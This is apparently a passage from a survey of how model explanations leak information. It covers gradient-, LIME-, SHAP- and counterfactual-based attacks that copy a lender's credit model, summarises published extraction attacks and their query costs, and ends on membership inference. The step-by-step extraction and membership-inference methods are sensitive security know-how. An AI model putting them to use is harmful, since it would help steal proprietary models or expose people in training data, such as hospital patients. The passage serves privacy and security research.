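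Equation solving is easiest to follow with a linear model. The lender's secret formula, 2 · income − 3 · debt − 1, has three unknowns: two weights and a constant. An attacker who submits an applicant at (0, 0) gets a score of −1, which is the constant. An applicant at (1, 0) scores 1, so the weight of income is 2. An applicant at (0, 1) scores −4, so the weight of debt is −3. Three queries reveal the formula, and a linear model with d features takes d + 1 queries.

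Many services return a probability p instead of a score, but this hardly slows the attacker down. If the lender uses the standard logistic conversion, the attacker recovers the score as ln(p / (1 − p)). A service that returns only "approve" or "decline" is harder to copy because the attacker has to search for the boundary between the two answers. The attacker also can never learn the scale of the formula, because a rescaled version, 4 · income − 6 · debt − 2, approves exactly the same people.

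If the attacker gets the gradient (2, −3) as well as the score, as in the earlier example, one query is enough to copy the model. If the service explains the probability p instead of the score, each entry of the gradient is the corresponding weight multiplied by p(1 − p). The attacker knows p, so dividing by p(1 − p) recovers the weights.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Oksuz and colleagues express marginal leakage, the extra success that an attack owes to the explanation, as a difference:

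Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures success, such as the fidelity of the copy, and A is the attack. The attacker receives outputs o and explanations e, has background knowledge K and may send Q queries. Everything except e must be the same on both sides.

The marginal leakage depends on how many queries the attacker can make. With one query to the loan service, an attacker who gets the gradient has a perfect copy, while one who gets only the score has a single equation with three unknowns. With three queries, both have perfect copies, so the marginal leakage is zero. The gradient's benefit can also be measured in queries saved. Here it reduces the number needed from three to one, and for a linear model with 1,000 features it would reduce the number from 1,001 to one.

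Many experiments do not allow this comparison because the researchers also changed the search strategy, the data or the copy's architecture when they added explanations. Oksuz and colleagues also ask researchers to say what they count as a query. To produce one LIME or Kernel SHAP explanation, a service may run its model thousands of times on altered inputs. A single request can therefore return a summary of thousands of predictions, which is cheap for an attacker who pays by the request.

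### How gradients expose a neural network

One query does not suffice for a neural network, whose gradient varies from input to input. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, worked out how many an attacker needs for a network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden units:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

Each hidden unit i computes a weighted sum of the inputs, using its own weights Aᵢ. The unit outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, which makes it a rectified linear unit (ReLU). The network multiplies each unit's output by wᵢ and adds the results.

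Each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, and these boundaries divide the input space into regions. Within a region the same units are on, so the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient is constant. When an input crosses one unit's boundary, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's contribution, wᵢAᵢ or its negative.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a network of two units, 2 · max(income, 0) − 3 · max(debt, 0). The attacker picks a line through the space of applicants, such as those whose debt is one less than their income, and asks for the gradient at two points on it. The gradient is (0, 0) at an income of −3, where both units are off, and (2, −3) at an income of 2, where both are on. At the midpoint, −0.5, the gradient is still (0, 0), so it must jump somewhere between −0.5 and 2. At the midpoint of that interval, 0.75, the gradient is (2, 0), so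 there is a jump between −0.5 and 0.75.

The attacker keeps halving the interval until probably only one boundary lies between its ends. Subtracting the gradients at the two ends gives (2, 0), the contribution of the first unit. The attacker then continues to the right, finds a second jump at an income of 1, where debt turns positive, and obtains (0, −3).

The attacker still can't tell from the jump at zero whether the unit is on for positive or negative incomes, because 2 · max(−income, 0) would have produced the same jump. The attacker resolves this for all the units together by solving 2h linear equations built from the network's outputs at suitably chosen inputs.

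Milli and colleagues prove that, for a network with d inputs and h hidden units, this procedure recovers a network with identical behaviour, with high probability, using on the order of h log h queries. It runs h binary searches, each taking on the order of log h steps. No method could use far fewer queries, since the network has dh + h parameters and each gradient supplies only d numbers. An attacker who receives only output values needs on the order of dh queries. For 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, that is about 78,000 queries without gradients and about 660 with them, ignoring constant factors.

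An attacker who gets precise scores can also estimate a gradient by changing each input slightly in turn and seeing how the score changes. For example, raising the loan applicant's income from 1 to 1.01 raises the score from −5 to −4.98, which implies a weight of 2. Each estimated gradient takes about d extra queries, one per input, so an attacker who is given gradients needs roughly d times fewer queries. The reduction is much larger for images, which have hundreds or thousands of pixels, than for a credit model with ten features.

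The proof assumes a network with a single hidden layer whose units have no constant terms. No unit's list of weights may be a combination of the others', so there can be no more hidden units than inputs. The proof also assumes that the attacker can query any point and receive exact outputs and gradients. The gradients must be exact because the search counts any difference between two of them as a jump, so a little random noise would produce false jumps everywhere. Milli and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to deeper networks.

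### Training a copy to match the gradients

For realistic networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method without guarantees. They trained a copy to reproduce the original model's outputs and gradients together, by minimising

‖∇f(x) − ∇f̂(x)‖² + λ · (difference between the outputs)

where f̂ is the copy and λ sets the weight of the outputs. They compared it with a copy trained on the outputs alone. The attacker could draw on 10,000 images from the same source as the original training data, and in the main experiments knew the original's architecture.

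On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network (a standard design for images) reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, copying the same type of network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. The advantage was smaller for more complex models. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two much deeper networks, gradients reduced the queries needed for 75 per cent accuracy by a factor of about ten.

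In that experiment, the gradients mostly gave the attacker a similar amount of information in far fewer requests. A gradient for a digit image has at least 784 entries, one per pixel, so 10 gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers. If an ordinary reply lists a score for each of the ten digits, 1,000 replies contain 10,000 numbers.

The method also worked when the attacker knew much less. When the attacker sent random noise instead of pictures of digits, 10 queries with gradients still produced a copy with 84 per cent accuracy, while 10,000 queries without them produced one with 71 per cent. On the photographs, accuracy for the convolutional network was 50 per cent after 10 queries with gradients and 11 per cent after 10,000 without them, which is barely better than guessing among ten classes. When the attacker did not know the architecture, the benefit of gradients varied. They reduced the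 number of queries by a factor of ten when a VGG11 copied a ResNet-18, but helped very little when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG11.

These figures measure how often the copy is correct (accuracy), not how often it agrees with the original (fidelity). Two classifiers that are each 95 per cent accurate may disagree on as many as 10 per cent of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs. A competitor who wants a working digit reader cares about accuracy, but fidelity matters more to someone who wants to use the copy to find inputs that fool the original.

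Later attacks extended the idea from raw gradients to other explanations. Oksuz and colleagues single out DTMEA, an attack by Yan and colleagues, because it compares training on predictions alone with training on predictions and explanations within the same design. Adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures), 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. The gains were smaller on the first two datasets, which are easier, probably because copies trained on predictions alone had little room to improve.

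The same approach works on graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. On one dataset of such graphs, an attack called EGSteal raised fidelity by 11.59 points over a comparable attack without explanations, though its gains varied with the network and the explanation method. Another attack by Yan and colleagues, XaMEA, kept part of its advantage when the service returned no explanations and the attacker had to derive them. Anyone with access to the predictions could obtain that part of the gain, so it is not leakage from the explanations the service releases.

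### Copying without any real data

The attackers described so far usually had suitable images to send. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Maini and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can generate the images instead, so a model trained on rare data, such as unusual medical scans, may be vulnerable even if outsiders have nothing similar. The attacker trains a generator network to turn random noise into images on which the copy and the original disagree as much as possible. The attacker then trains the copy on the original's answers to those images, and alternates between the two steps.

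To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how changing an image would change the disagreement. With the squared difference between the outputs as the measure, that rate of change is

2 · [f̂(x) − f(x)] · [∇f̂(x) − ∇f(x)]

The attacker owns the copy, so they can compute its output and gradient, and the service returns the original model's output, f(x). They lack only the original model's gradient, ∇f(x). Truong and colleagues estimated this gradient by making small changes to the image and querying again, which takes a great many queries. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) gets the gradient from the explanation instead.

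In the loan model, suppose the attacker's first copy is income − debt. For the applicant at (1, 2), the copy gives −1 and the original −5, so the difference is 4. The formula gives 2 · 4 · [(1, −1) − (2, −3)] = (−8, 16), so the attacker next tries a lower income and a higher debt. At (0, 3), the copy gives −3 and the original −10, so the difference grows to 7 and this applicant is more useful than the first for training the copy.

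Oksuz and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, the attack without gradients reached 81.13 per cent accuracy after 20 million queries. MEGEX, which uses gradients, reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million, an eighth as many, and 91.61 per cent after 20 million. At ten queries a second, 2.5 million would take about three days and 20 million more than three weeks, so a service would have plenty of time to notice either attack. Oksuz and colleagues therefore caution that the result does not make every service that returns gradients easy to copy.

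Real services also tend to process gradients before showing them to customers. *MEGEX*, a follow-up published in Japanese (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022), tested two common forms of processing: SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy versions of an image, and Integrated Gradients, which Google's cloud service offered. An attacker can in principle recover the gradient at an image from Integrated Gradients by requesting explanations of the image and of a slightly brighter version, then taking the difference. This requires a second query.

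| Explanation returned | Result on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient | High accuracy early on, as with full access to the model |
| SmoothGrad, 25 noisy versions | About 60% accuracy |
| SmoothGrad, 1 or 10 noisy versions | About 40% accuracy |
| Integrated Gradients | About 40% accuracy |

The copies in the last three rows scored below the 81 per cent reached without explanations in the earlier study. A sensible attacker would ignore those explanations, so their marginal leakage in this attack is zero. Miura and colleagues think the attempt to undo Integrated Gradients failed because a deep network has so many small regions that the two images usually fall into different ones.

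The results depended on the difficulty of the task. On Fashion-MNIST, SmoothGrad helped the attacker about as much as raw gradients did, and only Integrated Gradients failed. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, explanations can't have contributed much, because every method produced a similar copy, including one that trained on random images without improving the generator.

Milli and colleagues, by contrast, found practically no difference between raw gradients and SmoothGrad, even on CIFAR-10. This may be because the two attacks use gradients for different purposes. In Milli's experiments, the copy learned from averaged gradients on real photographs, and these are still useful for training when slightly inaccurate. In MEGEX, the gradient determines which artificial image the generator produces next, so errors can compound. A company therefore can't conclude from one failed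 attack that smoothing has made its explanations safe.

*Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* describes DMEAE, which combines the two approaches by generating its own images and penalising the copy when its explanations differ from the original model's. Oksuz and colleagues report that DMEAE outperformed the attack by Truong and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

### Using LIME and SHAP to choose the next query

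LIME and SHAP also work on models without gradients, and the machine learning platforms of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google have offered them. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) used both methods to copy decision trees, logistic regressions and other models that a person could read if the owner did not keep them secret.

The attack starts with a small set of realistic records, as few as one for each class the model can predict. The attacker also knows the type of model, the names of the classes and the range of each feature. The service returns a class and an explanation for each record. The attacker picks the features that the explanation ranks highest, changes those features one at a time to create new records, and submits the new records too. When the query budget runs out, the attacker trains a copy on all the records and the service's answers.

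For the loan applicant at (1, 2), SHAP gives this attacker values of 2 for income and −6 for debt, which suggest changing debt first but not by how much. LIME also ranks the features, but its explanation includes the edge of a bin as well. By default, LIME sorts each continuous feature in a table into four bins with equal numbers of records. Its explanation might read "debt above 0.67", because a quarter of applicants have debts above that figure.

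The edge in LIME's explanation, a debt of 0.67, can make the next query more informative. An attacker with SHAP who changes debt by one unit tries 1 and 3, and the lender declines both applicants. An attacker with LIME instead tries one unit below the edge, at −0.33. That applicant scores about 2 and the lender approves, so after one step the attacker has examples on both sides of the boundary. For this income, though, the lender's decision changes at a debt of 0.33, not at the edge. A counterfactual explanation would have given a point near the boundary.

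Oksuz and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets and report that it needed far fewer queries than earlier attacks to get similar results. For a logistic regression on breast cancer data, 100 queries were enough to build a copy that agreed closely with the original. The attack did not work on images, where changing one pixel reveals almost nothing, and complex decision trees required a larger and more varied set of starting records. The experiments show that the complete attack works, but not how much the explanations contribute compared with the search.

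### What the explanations contributed

Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, tested the AUTOLYCUS attack by changing one element at a time, across 30 combinations of six tabular datasets and five types of model.

Magara and colleagues began by replacing the explanation's ranking with a random choice of features. Compared with the random choice, SHAP's ranking changed the copy's fidelity by an average of −0.16 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.77 to 1.35. LIME's ranking changed it by −0.64 points, and its interval also included zero. The effect varied widely, however. On a dataset of mushrooms, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 for a logistic regression. They found no rule for predicting which models the ranking would help an attacker copy.

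One reason may be that changing an important feature is not necessarily informative. If debt dominates the lender's decision about an applicant, the attacker soon learns a good deal about debt, but the copy will still be wrong about people for whom the decision depends mainly on income. Choosing features at random covers both debt and income.

Stepping from the edge of a LIME bin instead of from the record's current value raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average, with an interval from 2.70 to 11.14. The largest gain, from 39.5 to 80.4 per cent, was for a logistic regression that sorts records into 17 crops using seven continuous features. The edges helped little with features such as colour, whose categories have no natural order.

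Magara and colleagues then asked whether the attacker needs the service to supply the edges. By default, LIME places them at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a sample of background records, so they depend only on the data and would be the same for any model the company trained. An attacker with similar records can compute the percentiles without the service. In the 12 combinations where edges had clearly helped, the attacker's own edges worked as well as the service's. The average difference was 0.71 points in the attacker's favour, with an interval that just included zero. On the crop data, one record per crop was enough to match the service's edges for two of the models.

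The researchers therefore built an attack, also called CUTPURSE, that requests no explanations. It computes its own bin edges and mixes features from different records to reach new parts of the input space. It also takes pairs of records that the model classifies differently and repeatedly halves the distance between them to get close to the model's decision boundary.

| Attack | Choice of features | Source of bin edges | Mean fidelity of the copy |
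|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search, predictions only | Random | None | 68.8% |
| AUTOLYCUS, with edges withheld | LIME's ranking | None | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS | LIME's ranking | The service | 76.3% |
| Basic search with the attacker's edges | Random | The attacker's records | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | Random | The attacker's records | 80.1% |

The fourth row shows that an attacker with suitable records can get the same benefit without LIME. For that attacker, LIME leaks about nothing extra, despite the 7.5-point difference in fidelity between the first and third rows. The further gain in the last row comes from a better search, not from explanations. A company that responded to AUTOLYCUS by withholding the edges would remove that attack's advantage but would not stop CUTPURSE, which was 16.3 points better than the restricted AUTOLYCUS on the datasets with continuous features.

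### Where the CUTPURSE result stops

The attacker in these experiments had realistic records from every class. When Magara and colleagues restricted the attacker to 6 of the 17 crops, or to 4 of the 10 classes in a dataset of handwritten digits, the service's edges became more useful. They performed better than the attacker's own in all eight combinations tested, by 5.41 points on average. An attacker who knows little about the data can therefore learn something useful from LIME, though about the company's records and not its model. The lack of starting records reduced fidelity by 20.2 points, while poorer edges alone reduced it by 1.3.

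The experiments cover tabular data, the default settings of LIME and SHAP, and copies of the same type as the original model. They do not cover neural networks, for which the evidence from gradients suggests the opposite. They also use feature attributions only to rank features, discarding the attribution values.

For a linear model, those numbers are nearly as revealing as a gradient if SHAP ignores correlations, because they change in proportion to the weights. The applicant at (1, 2) receives (2, −6), and one at (2, 1) receives (4, −3). From the first applicant to the second, income rises by 1 and its value by 2, so its weight is 2. Debt falls by 1 and its value rises by 3, so its weight is −3. Either applicant's score then gives the constant. Two queries are enough however many features the model has, and the attacker does not have to know the averages. AUTOLYCUS would have used the same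 two explanations only to learn that debt mattered more for the first applicant and income for the second.

The service that Magara and colleagues studied also returned the probability of every class, which makes some of the models easier to copy than their results suggest. In a logistic regression with several classes, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is a linear function of the features. With seven features, each function has eight unknowns, so if the probabilities are exact, the same eight well-chosen queries determine the functions for all 17 crops. CUTPURSE reached 91.6 per cent fidelity on that model with a budget of 1,000. Explanations add very little to an attack on a logistic regression whose exact probabilities are returned, because equation solving of the kind Tramèr and colleagues used in 2016 can already copy it.

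## Copying a model from counterfactual explanations

Equation solving requires scores or exact probabilities, so a lender can block it by returning only "approve" or "decline". But if the lender also tells rejected applicants what would have secured the loan, each of these explanations reveals a point at or near the boundary between the two answers. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) describes a disagreement about how much this matters. Some researchers, including Wachter and colleagues, think a counterfactual keeps a model's internal logic private because it reveals only a few dependencies around one input. Others consider it a security risk, and the attacks published since 2020 support this view.

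### What one counterfactual discloses

A label shows which side of the boundary an applicant is on, but not how far away it is. Suppose an attacker knows that the lender declines the applicant at (1, 2) and approves one at (1, 0). By repeatedly halving the gap between the two debts, the attacker can find the debt at which the decision changes (0.33) to within 0.01 in eight more queries. These queries locate one point on the boundary but don't reveal the boundary's direction.

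The nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance, about (1.77, 0.85) for this applicant, gives both the direction of the boundary and a point on it. The lender declines everyone closer to the applicant at (1, 2), so the boundary is tangent to the circle centered on the applicant that passes through the counterfactual. The step from the applicant to the counterfactual is a radius of that circle, so it is perpendicular to the boundary and parallel to the model's weights, (2, −3). At the counterfactual, 2 · income − 3 · debt equals 1, so the boundary is the line 2 · income − 3 · debt = 1. After one query, the attacker has a copy that makes the same decisions as the lender.

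Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one counterfactual is enough to copy a linear model with any number of features, if it is exactly the nearest point on the decision boundary and the distance measure is smooth, as straight-line distance is. The result also covers logistic regression. Banks often use such models because their regulators emphasise explainability. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) show in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* that the step from the original input to the counterfactual is also perpendicular to a smoothly curved boundary where they meet, so each counterfactual reveals the boundary's position and slope at one point.

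The service discloses less if it minimises the total change, which is the absolute change in income plus the absolute change in debt. The applicant's counterfactual is then (1, 0.33), which changes only debt. This gives the attacker one point on the boundary. It also shows that debt weighs at least as much as income, because changing debt alone gave the smallest total change. Many lines through that point fit both facts. All of them imply that the lender declines an applicant at (1.5, 1), whose debt exceeds 0.33 by more than their income exceeds 1. For an applicant at (2, 0.5), whose income exceeds 1 by more than their debt exceeds 0.33, some of the lines imply approval and others imply refusal.

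A second query, at (2, 2), resolves this. Its counterfactual is (2, 1), and two points determine a line. For distance measures of this kind, Otto and colleagues give a procedure that normally recovers a linear model with d features from d + 1 counterfactuals. A model with 1,000 features would take 1,001 queries instead of one. An attacker who receives exact scores needs the same number, so these counterfactuals don't reduce the queries that attacker needs, but they greatly help an attacker who would otherwise receive only decisions.

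### Training a copy on counterfactuals

For nonlinear models, an attacker can use counterfactuals as extra training examples. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested this on small neural networks they had trained on the Adult, COMPAS and Taiwanese credit card data. Their attacker sends a batch of records, receives a decision and a counterfactual for each, and trains a copy on the records and the counterfactuals. Since every counterfactual has the opposite outcome from its query, the copy's training data contains equal numbers of both classes even when one is rare. The attack assumes that the service gives counterfactuals to everyone, including people who received a favourable decision.

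On the Adult data, 1,000 queries produced a copy with 94 to 95 per cent fidelity when the attacker had records from the same source as the training data. An attacker who knew only each feature's individual distribution, and combined values at random, reached about 93 per cent. An attacker with no knowledge of the data drew values uniformly and reached 84 to 86 per cent. Knowing the original network's architecture made little difference.

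Aïvodji and colleagues also trained a comparison copy on 8,059 predictions without counterfactuals. It had 81 per cent fidelity and predicted people's true incomes correctly 76 per cent of the time. Dissanayake and Dutta count 24,720 people with the lower income among the 32,561 in the Adult training data, which is also 76 per cent. A copy that predicted a low income for everyone would therefore be about as accurate, so the comparison copy may have learned almost nothing. On COMPAS, the fidelity of the copy without counterfactuals rose from 71 to 85 per cent when the researchers tried several architectures, which also suggests that the original comparison was weak. The experiment shows that the attack works, but it probably overstates how much extra information the counterfactuals leak.

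Wang and colleagues provide firmer evidence from two artificial and three real datasets. With few queries, attacks that used counterfactuals copied the model more faithfully than attacks that used only predictions, but the gap narrowed as queries increased. Counterfactuals therefore seem mainly to reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, as gradients do.

Aïvodji and colleagues also let the service return several counterfactuals for each query. They used DiCE, a program that looks for counterfactuals close to the original record but different from one another, so that a person can choose among them. Fidelity rose as the number of counterfactuals per query increased to three, five and seven.

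The loan example shows why variety helps the attacker. Suppose the lender offers the applicant at (1, 2) two options, reducing debt to 0.33 or raising income to 3.5. Both resulting points are on the boundary, so together they determine the whole line. The sizes of the changes give the weights more directly. Debt has to fall by 1.67 or income has to rise by 2.5 to make up the same shortfall, so their weights are in the ratio −1/1.67 to 1/2.5, or −3 to 2. A single option chosen for the smallest total change would not have revealed the slope of the boundary. If the lender gives one option for each feature, changing only that feature, a single query reveals the boundary of any linear model in which every feature has a nonzero weight.

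### Boundary shift

A copy trained on queries and their counterfactuals tends to put the decision boundary in the wrong place. The queries may be far from the original model's boundary, while the counterfactuals lie just beyond it. Training usually leaves room on both sides of a boundary, so the copy's boundary shifts towards the middle of the gap between the queries and the counterfactuals.

The midpoint between a single query at (1, 2) and its counterfactual at (1.77, 0.85) is about (1.38, 1.42). The lender gives an applicant at that point a score of −2.5. A copy with its boundary there would approve everyone scoring between −2.5 and 0, whom the lender declines. More queries reduce the error but cost money and attract attention.

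Wang and colleagues correct the shift by submitting the counterfactual as a new query and asking for its counterfactual. Suppose the lender's search stops as soon as the score is 0.1 past the boundary. The first reply is about (1.78, 0.82), with a score of 0.1, and the second is about (1.75, 0.87), with a score of −0.1. The two points are equally far from the boundary on opposite sides, so a copy trained on them puts its boundary halfway between them, which is where the lender's boundary is. The difference between the points also gives the direction of the weights. Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair is enough to copy a linear model, even if the service's counterfactuals always lie a little past the boundary.

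They have no such proof for neural networks, but their attack produced the most faithful copies on all five datasets when queries were few, and its results varied less from run to run than those of earlier attacks. A service can't easily prevent the attack by requiring counterfactuals to have a higher probability of approval. Raising the required probability from 60 to 90 per cent hardly changed the results, because a trained network's probability tends to rise so steeply just past the boundary that a counterfactual at 90 per cent can still be close to one at 60 per cent.

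The attack's weakness is its second step, which requires the service to tell an approved applicant what changes would lead to a refusal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are uncommon but point out that they could warn people what to avoid. A lender that explains only its refusals would block the attack while still giving the people it turns down the same explanations.

### Counterfactuals for rejected applicants only

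That restriction does not stop Dissanayake and Dutta's attack. They assume that the service returns a decision for every query, and a counterfactual only when the decision is unfavourable. They consider this the more common arrangement, though they provide no survey of real services.

They correct the boundary shift by changing how they train the copy. Ordinary training would label a counterfactual as an approved applicant and push its predicted probability towards 1, which moves the copy's boundary away from it. Their method, counterfactual clamping, penalizes the copy only if it gives the counterfactual a probability below 0.5, so the point can lie right on the copy's boundary. Ordinary queries keep the usual penalty for wrong answers.

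With 400 queries against neural networks of known architecture, clamping raised fidelity above that of Aïvodji and colleagues' method, from 91 to 94 per cent on Adult, from 92 to 96 on COMPAS, from 89 to 99 on the credit card data and from 91 to 96 on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit. The gain on Adult is about as large as the 3.2-point spread reported for each figure. These results are stronger evidence of copying than the earlier ones because the classes were roughly equal in size, so a copy that gave everyone the same answer would agree with the model only about half the time. Both attacks use counterfactuals, however, so the comparison does not measure how much the counterfactuals help beyond the predictions alone.

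Dissanayake and Dutta also work out how the number of queries affects the error when every counterfactual is exactly the nearest. Each one then supplies a flat surface that touches the boundary. If the approved applicants form a convex region, one without dents, the whole region lies on one side of each surface. The surfaces together enclose it in a polytope, a shape with flat sides, much as a polygon can enclose a circle. More queries give the polytope more sides and a closer fit. For a smooth boundary and a large number n of random queries, the expected share of inputs on which the copy is wrong shrinks in proportion to

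n^(−2/(d − 1))

where d is the number of features. With three features, ten times as many queries reduce the error to a tenth. With 11 features, halving the error takes 32 times as many. In their experiments the error fell faster than the formula predicts.

Few real models have convex approval regions, so they derive a second result for networks of rectified linear units, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces. They divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each. One exact counterfactual in a cell then discloses all of the boundary there. The probability that n random queries reach every cell on the boundary is at least

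1 − k · (1 − v)ⁿ

Here k is the number of cells that the boundary crosses. Each of these cells receives the counterfactuals from some share of the input space, and v is the smallest such share. If k is 100 and v is 1 per cent, 757 queries succeed with a probability of at least 95 per cent. A more intricate boundary crosses more cells and leaves some of them harder to reach, which raises the number of queries needed. Dissanayake and Dutta cannot calculate k and v for an actual network, so they can use the formula to explain what makes a model hard to copy, but not to predict how many queries a thief would need.

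### Exact copies and exact counterfactuals

Decision trees are especially easy to copy because each of their boundaries is a threshold on one feature. If a lender's tree declines everyone whose debt is above 0.5, the nearest counterfactual for the applicant at (1, 2) is (1, 0.5). The attacker reads the feature and the threshold from the reply.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an attack that uses counterfactuals to copy tree-based models. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack recovers decision trees and random forests exactly, so the copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input. In many settings it needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier attack that traces a tree's branches from its predictions. Khouna and colleagues measured fidelity on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space as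 well as on ordinary test data, because a copy can match the original on all typical records and still lack a branch that few people reach. The attack assumes that each counterfactual is locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment would improve it.

The threat that exact copying poses to real services depends largely on how precise their counterfactuals are. Suppose the lender's search stops early and sends the applicant at (1, 2) to (1.9, 0.8), which is enough for approval but is not the nearest such point. The changes in income and debt are now in the ratio 3 to −4, so the attacker infers the boundary 3 · income − 4 · debt = 2.5. That copy would decline an applicant at (0, −0.5), whom the lender approves. Otto and colleagues acknowledge that services often use search methods that return inexact counterfactuals, and Dissanayake and Dutta designed clamping for that reason. Otto and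 colleagues' proof also assumes that every feature is continuous and free to change, which excludes categories such as occupation and fixed attributes such as age.

A margin offers little protection if the attacker knows its size. Some lenders might want advice that still holds if the applicant's figures change slightly, so they require everyone within a distance of 0.2 of the counterfactual to qualify. The applicant at (1, 2) would then receive (1.88, 0.68), which is 0.2 further along the same line. An attacker who knows the margin can move back 0.2 along that line to find the boundary. Otto and colleagues conclude that such robust counterfactuals add a layer of privacy, because the attacker must also ask for the decision on each query, which doubles the number of queries. But a lender that explains a refusal has already disclosed its decision, so in practice the attacker doesn't need the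 extra queries.

The papers by Aïvodji, Wang, Dissanayake, Otto and their colleagues show what a service would disclose if it released counterfactuals of a given kind. Otto and colleagues offer proofs and worked examples, and the others did not carry out their attacks on commercial services. None of the papers documents which counterfactuals commercial services return.

### Useful advice and disclosure

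Rejected applicants want advice that takes little effort to follow, offers a choice and describes a situation they could be in. Aïvodji and colleagues argue that the more realistic explanations become, the more information they leak. The conflict between helping applicants and protecting the model is clearest for effort and choice, because the change that takes the least effort ends at the model's decision boundary, where an attacker wants a point, and each alternative adds another point. In their experiments with DiCE, copies of the model tended to be more faithful when the program put more weight on making the counterfactuals varied and close to the original input.

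Other proposals for better advice could have the same effect. In *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) note that a single counterfactual may be out of a person's reach, so their method returns a region to choose from. For the loan applicant, this might be any income above 1.8 combined with any debt below 0.86. The attacker learns that the lender approves everyone in that region, and that its corner is probably near the decision boundary.

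For realism, the evidence is mixed. Dissanayake and Dutta repeated the clamping attack on the HELOC data with six ways of generating counterfactuals.

| Counterfactual returned | Fidelity after 100 queries | Fidelity after 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest by straight-line distance | 95% | 96% |
| Smallest total change | 95% | 96% |
| Fixed features left unchanged (DiCE) | 94% | 95% |
| Nearest real record with a favourable outcome | 95% | 96% |
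| Robust (ROAR) | 92% | 95% |
| Generated to resemble real data (C-CHVAE) | 80% | 82% |

Of the two methods that aim for realism, the one that returns real records helped the attacker as much as the nearest points did, while C-CHVAE, which generates records, helped much less. Dissanayake and Dutta found that most methods other than the first often return points well inside the favourable region, so distance from the boundary cannot by itself explain why only C-CHVAE stands out. This result comes from one dataset and one method, so it is worth investigating further, but a company could not yet rely on it as a defence.

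Otto and colleagues advise protecting linear models by minimising total change, but in the table that measure gave these neural networks no protection at 100 queries or more. Wang and colleagues found that, on real datasets with very few queries, straight-line distance helped the attacker more than total change did, so the choice of measure may delay theft without preventing it.

More realistic advice may suit some applicants better even though it requires a larger change. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2021 paper, found that plausible counterfactuals changed less than the closest ones when the researchers slightly altered a person's data. But if the lender moved its advice away from the boundary and told the applicant at (1, 2) to reach (2.5, 0), the required change would be 2.5 instead of 1.39, and someone who could have managed the smaller change might give up.

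Advice that is less useful to applicants can still be just as useful to someone copying the model. In one example from the Adult dataset, DiCE generated a counterfactual in which a 33-year-old woman would be classified as a high earner if she had a doctorate and capital gains of $33,703 and worked one hour less a week. Few people could make those changes, but an attacker can train a copy of the model on this counterfactual as readily as on a realistic one.

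Applicants may also have good reasons to copy a model. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that applying for a credit card can lower a person's credit score, so people might pool the counterfactuals they have received and use a reconstructed model to judge their chances before applying. This would expose the lender's model as much as a theft would, even though each applicant had asked only about their own case.

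## Personal data and weak points exposed by explanations

Model theft mainly harms the owner, but explanations can also expose personal data. They can reveal something about the people whose records the company used to train the model, and about the people whose cases it explains, such as the loan applicant at (1, 2), who may not be in the training data.

The usual attack on training data is membership inference. The attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether the company used it to train the model. This matters when being in the dataset is itself sensitive. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) tests attacks on several datasets. One holds records of diabetic patients from 130 American hospitals, so anyone an attacker can place in it has diabetes and has been in hospital.

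### How training leaves a trace

Models usually fit their training records better than new ones. Training pushes the decision boundary away from those records, so they tend to end up further from it than similar records the model has never seen. Shokri and colleagues (2021) built an attack on the fact that gradients reflect this distance. Near the boundary, a small change in a feature moves the predicted probability a great deal, so the entries of the gradient are large and differ widely. Far from it, they are all close to zero. The attacker computes the variance of the M entries,

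(1/M) · Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)²

where ḡ is their average, and guesses that records with a low variance were in the training data.

If the lender explains the probability of approval, p, the gradient is p(1 − p) · (2, −3). For an applicant exactly on the boundary, p is 0.5, the gradient is (0.5, −0.75) and the variance is 0.39. For the applicant at (1, 2), p is about 0.7 per cent and the variance is only 0.0003. The variance therefore reveals how far an applicant is from the boundary, but not whether the applicant was in the training data, because a model with only three parameters cannot bend its boundary away from one particular person. Evidence of membership appears in models flexible enough to overfit. Oksuz and colleagues report that the leakage Shokri's team found varied with overfitting, the number of features and the number of classes, and that raw gradients generally leaked more than Integrated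 Gradients.

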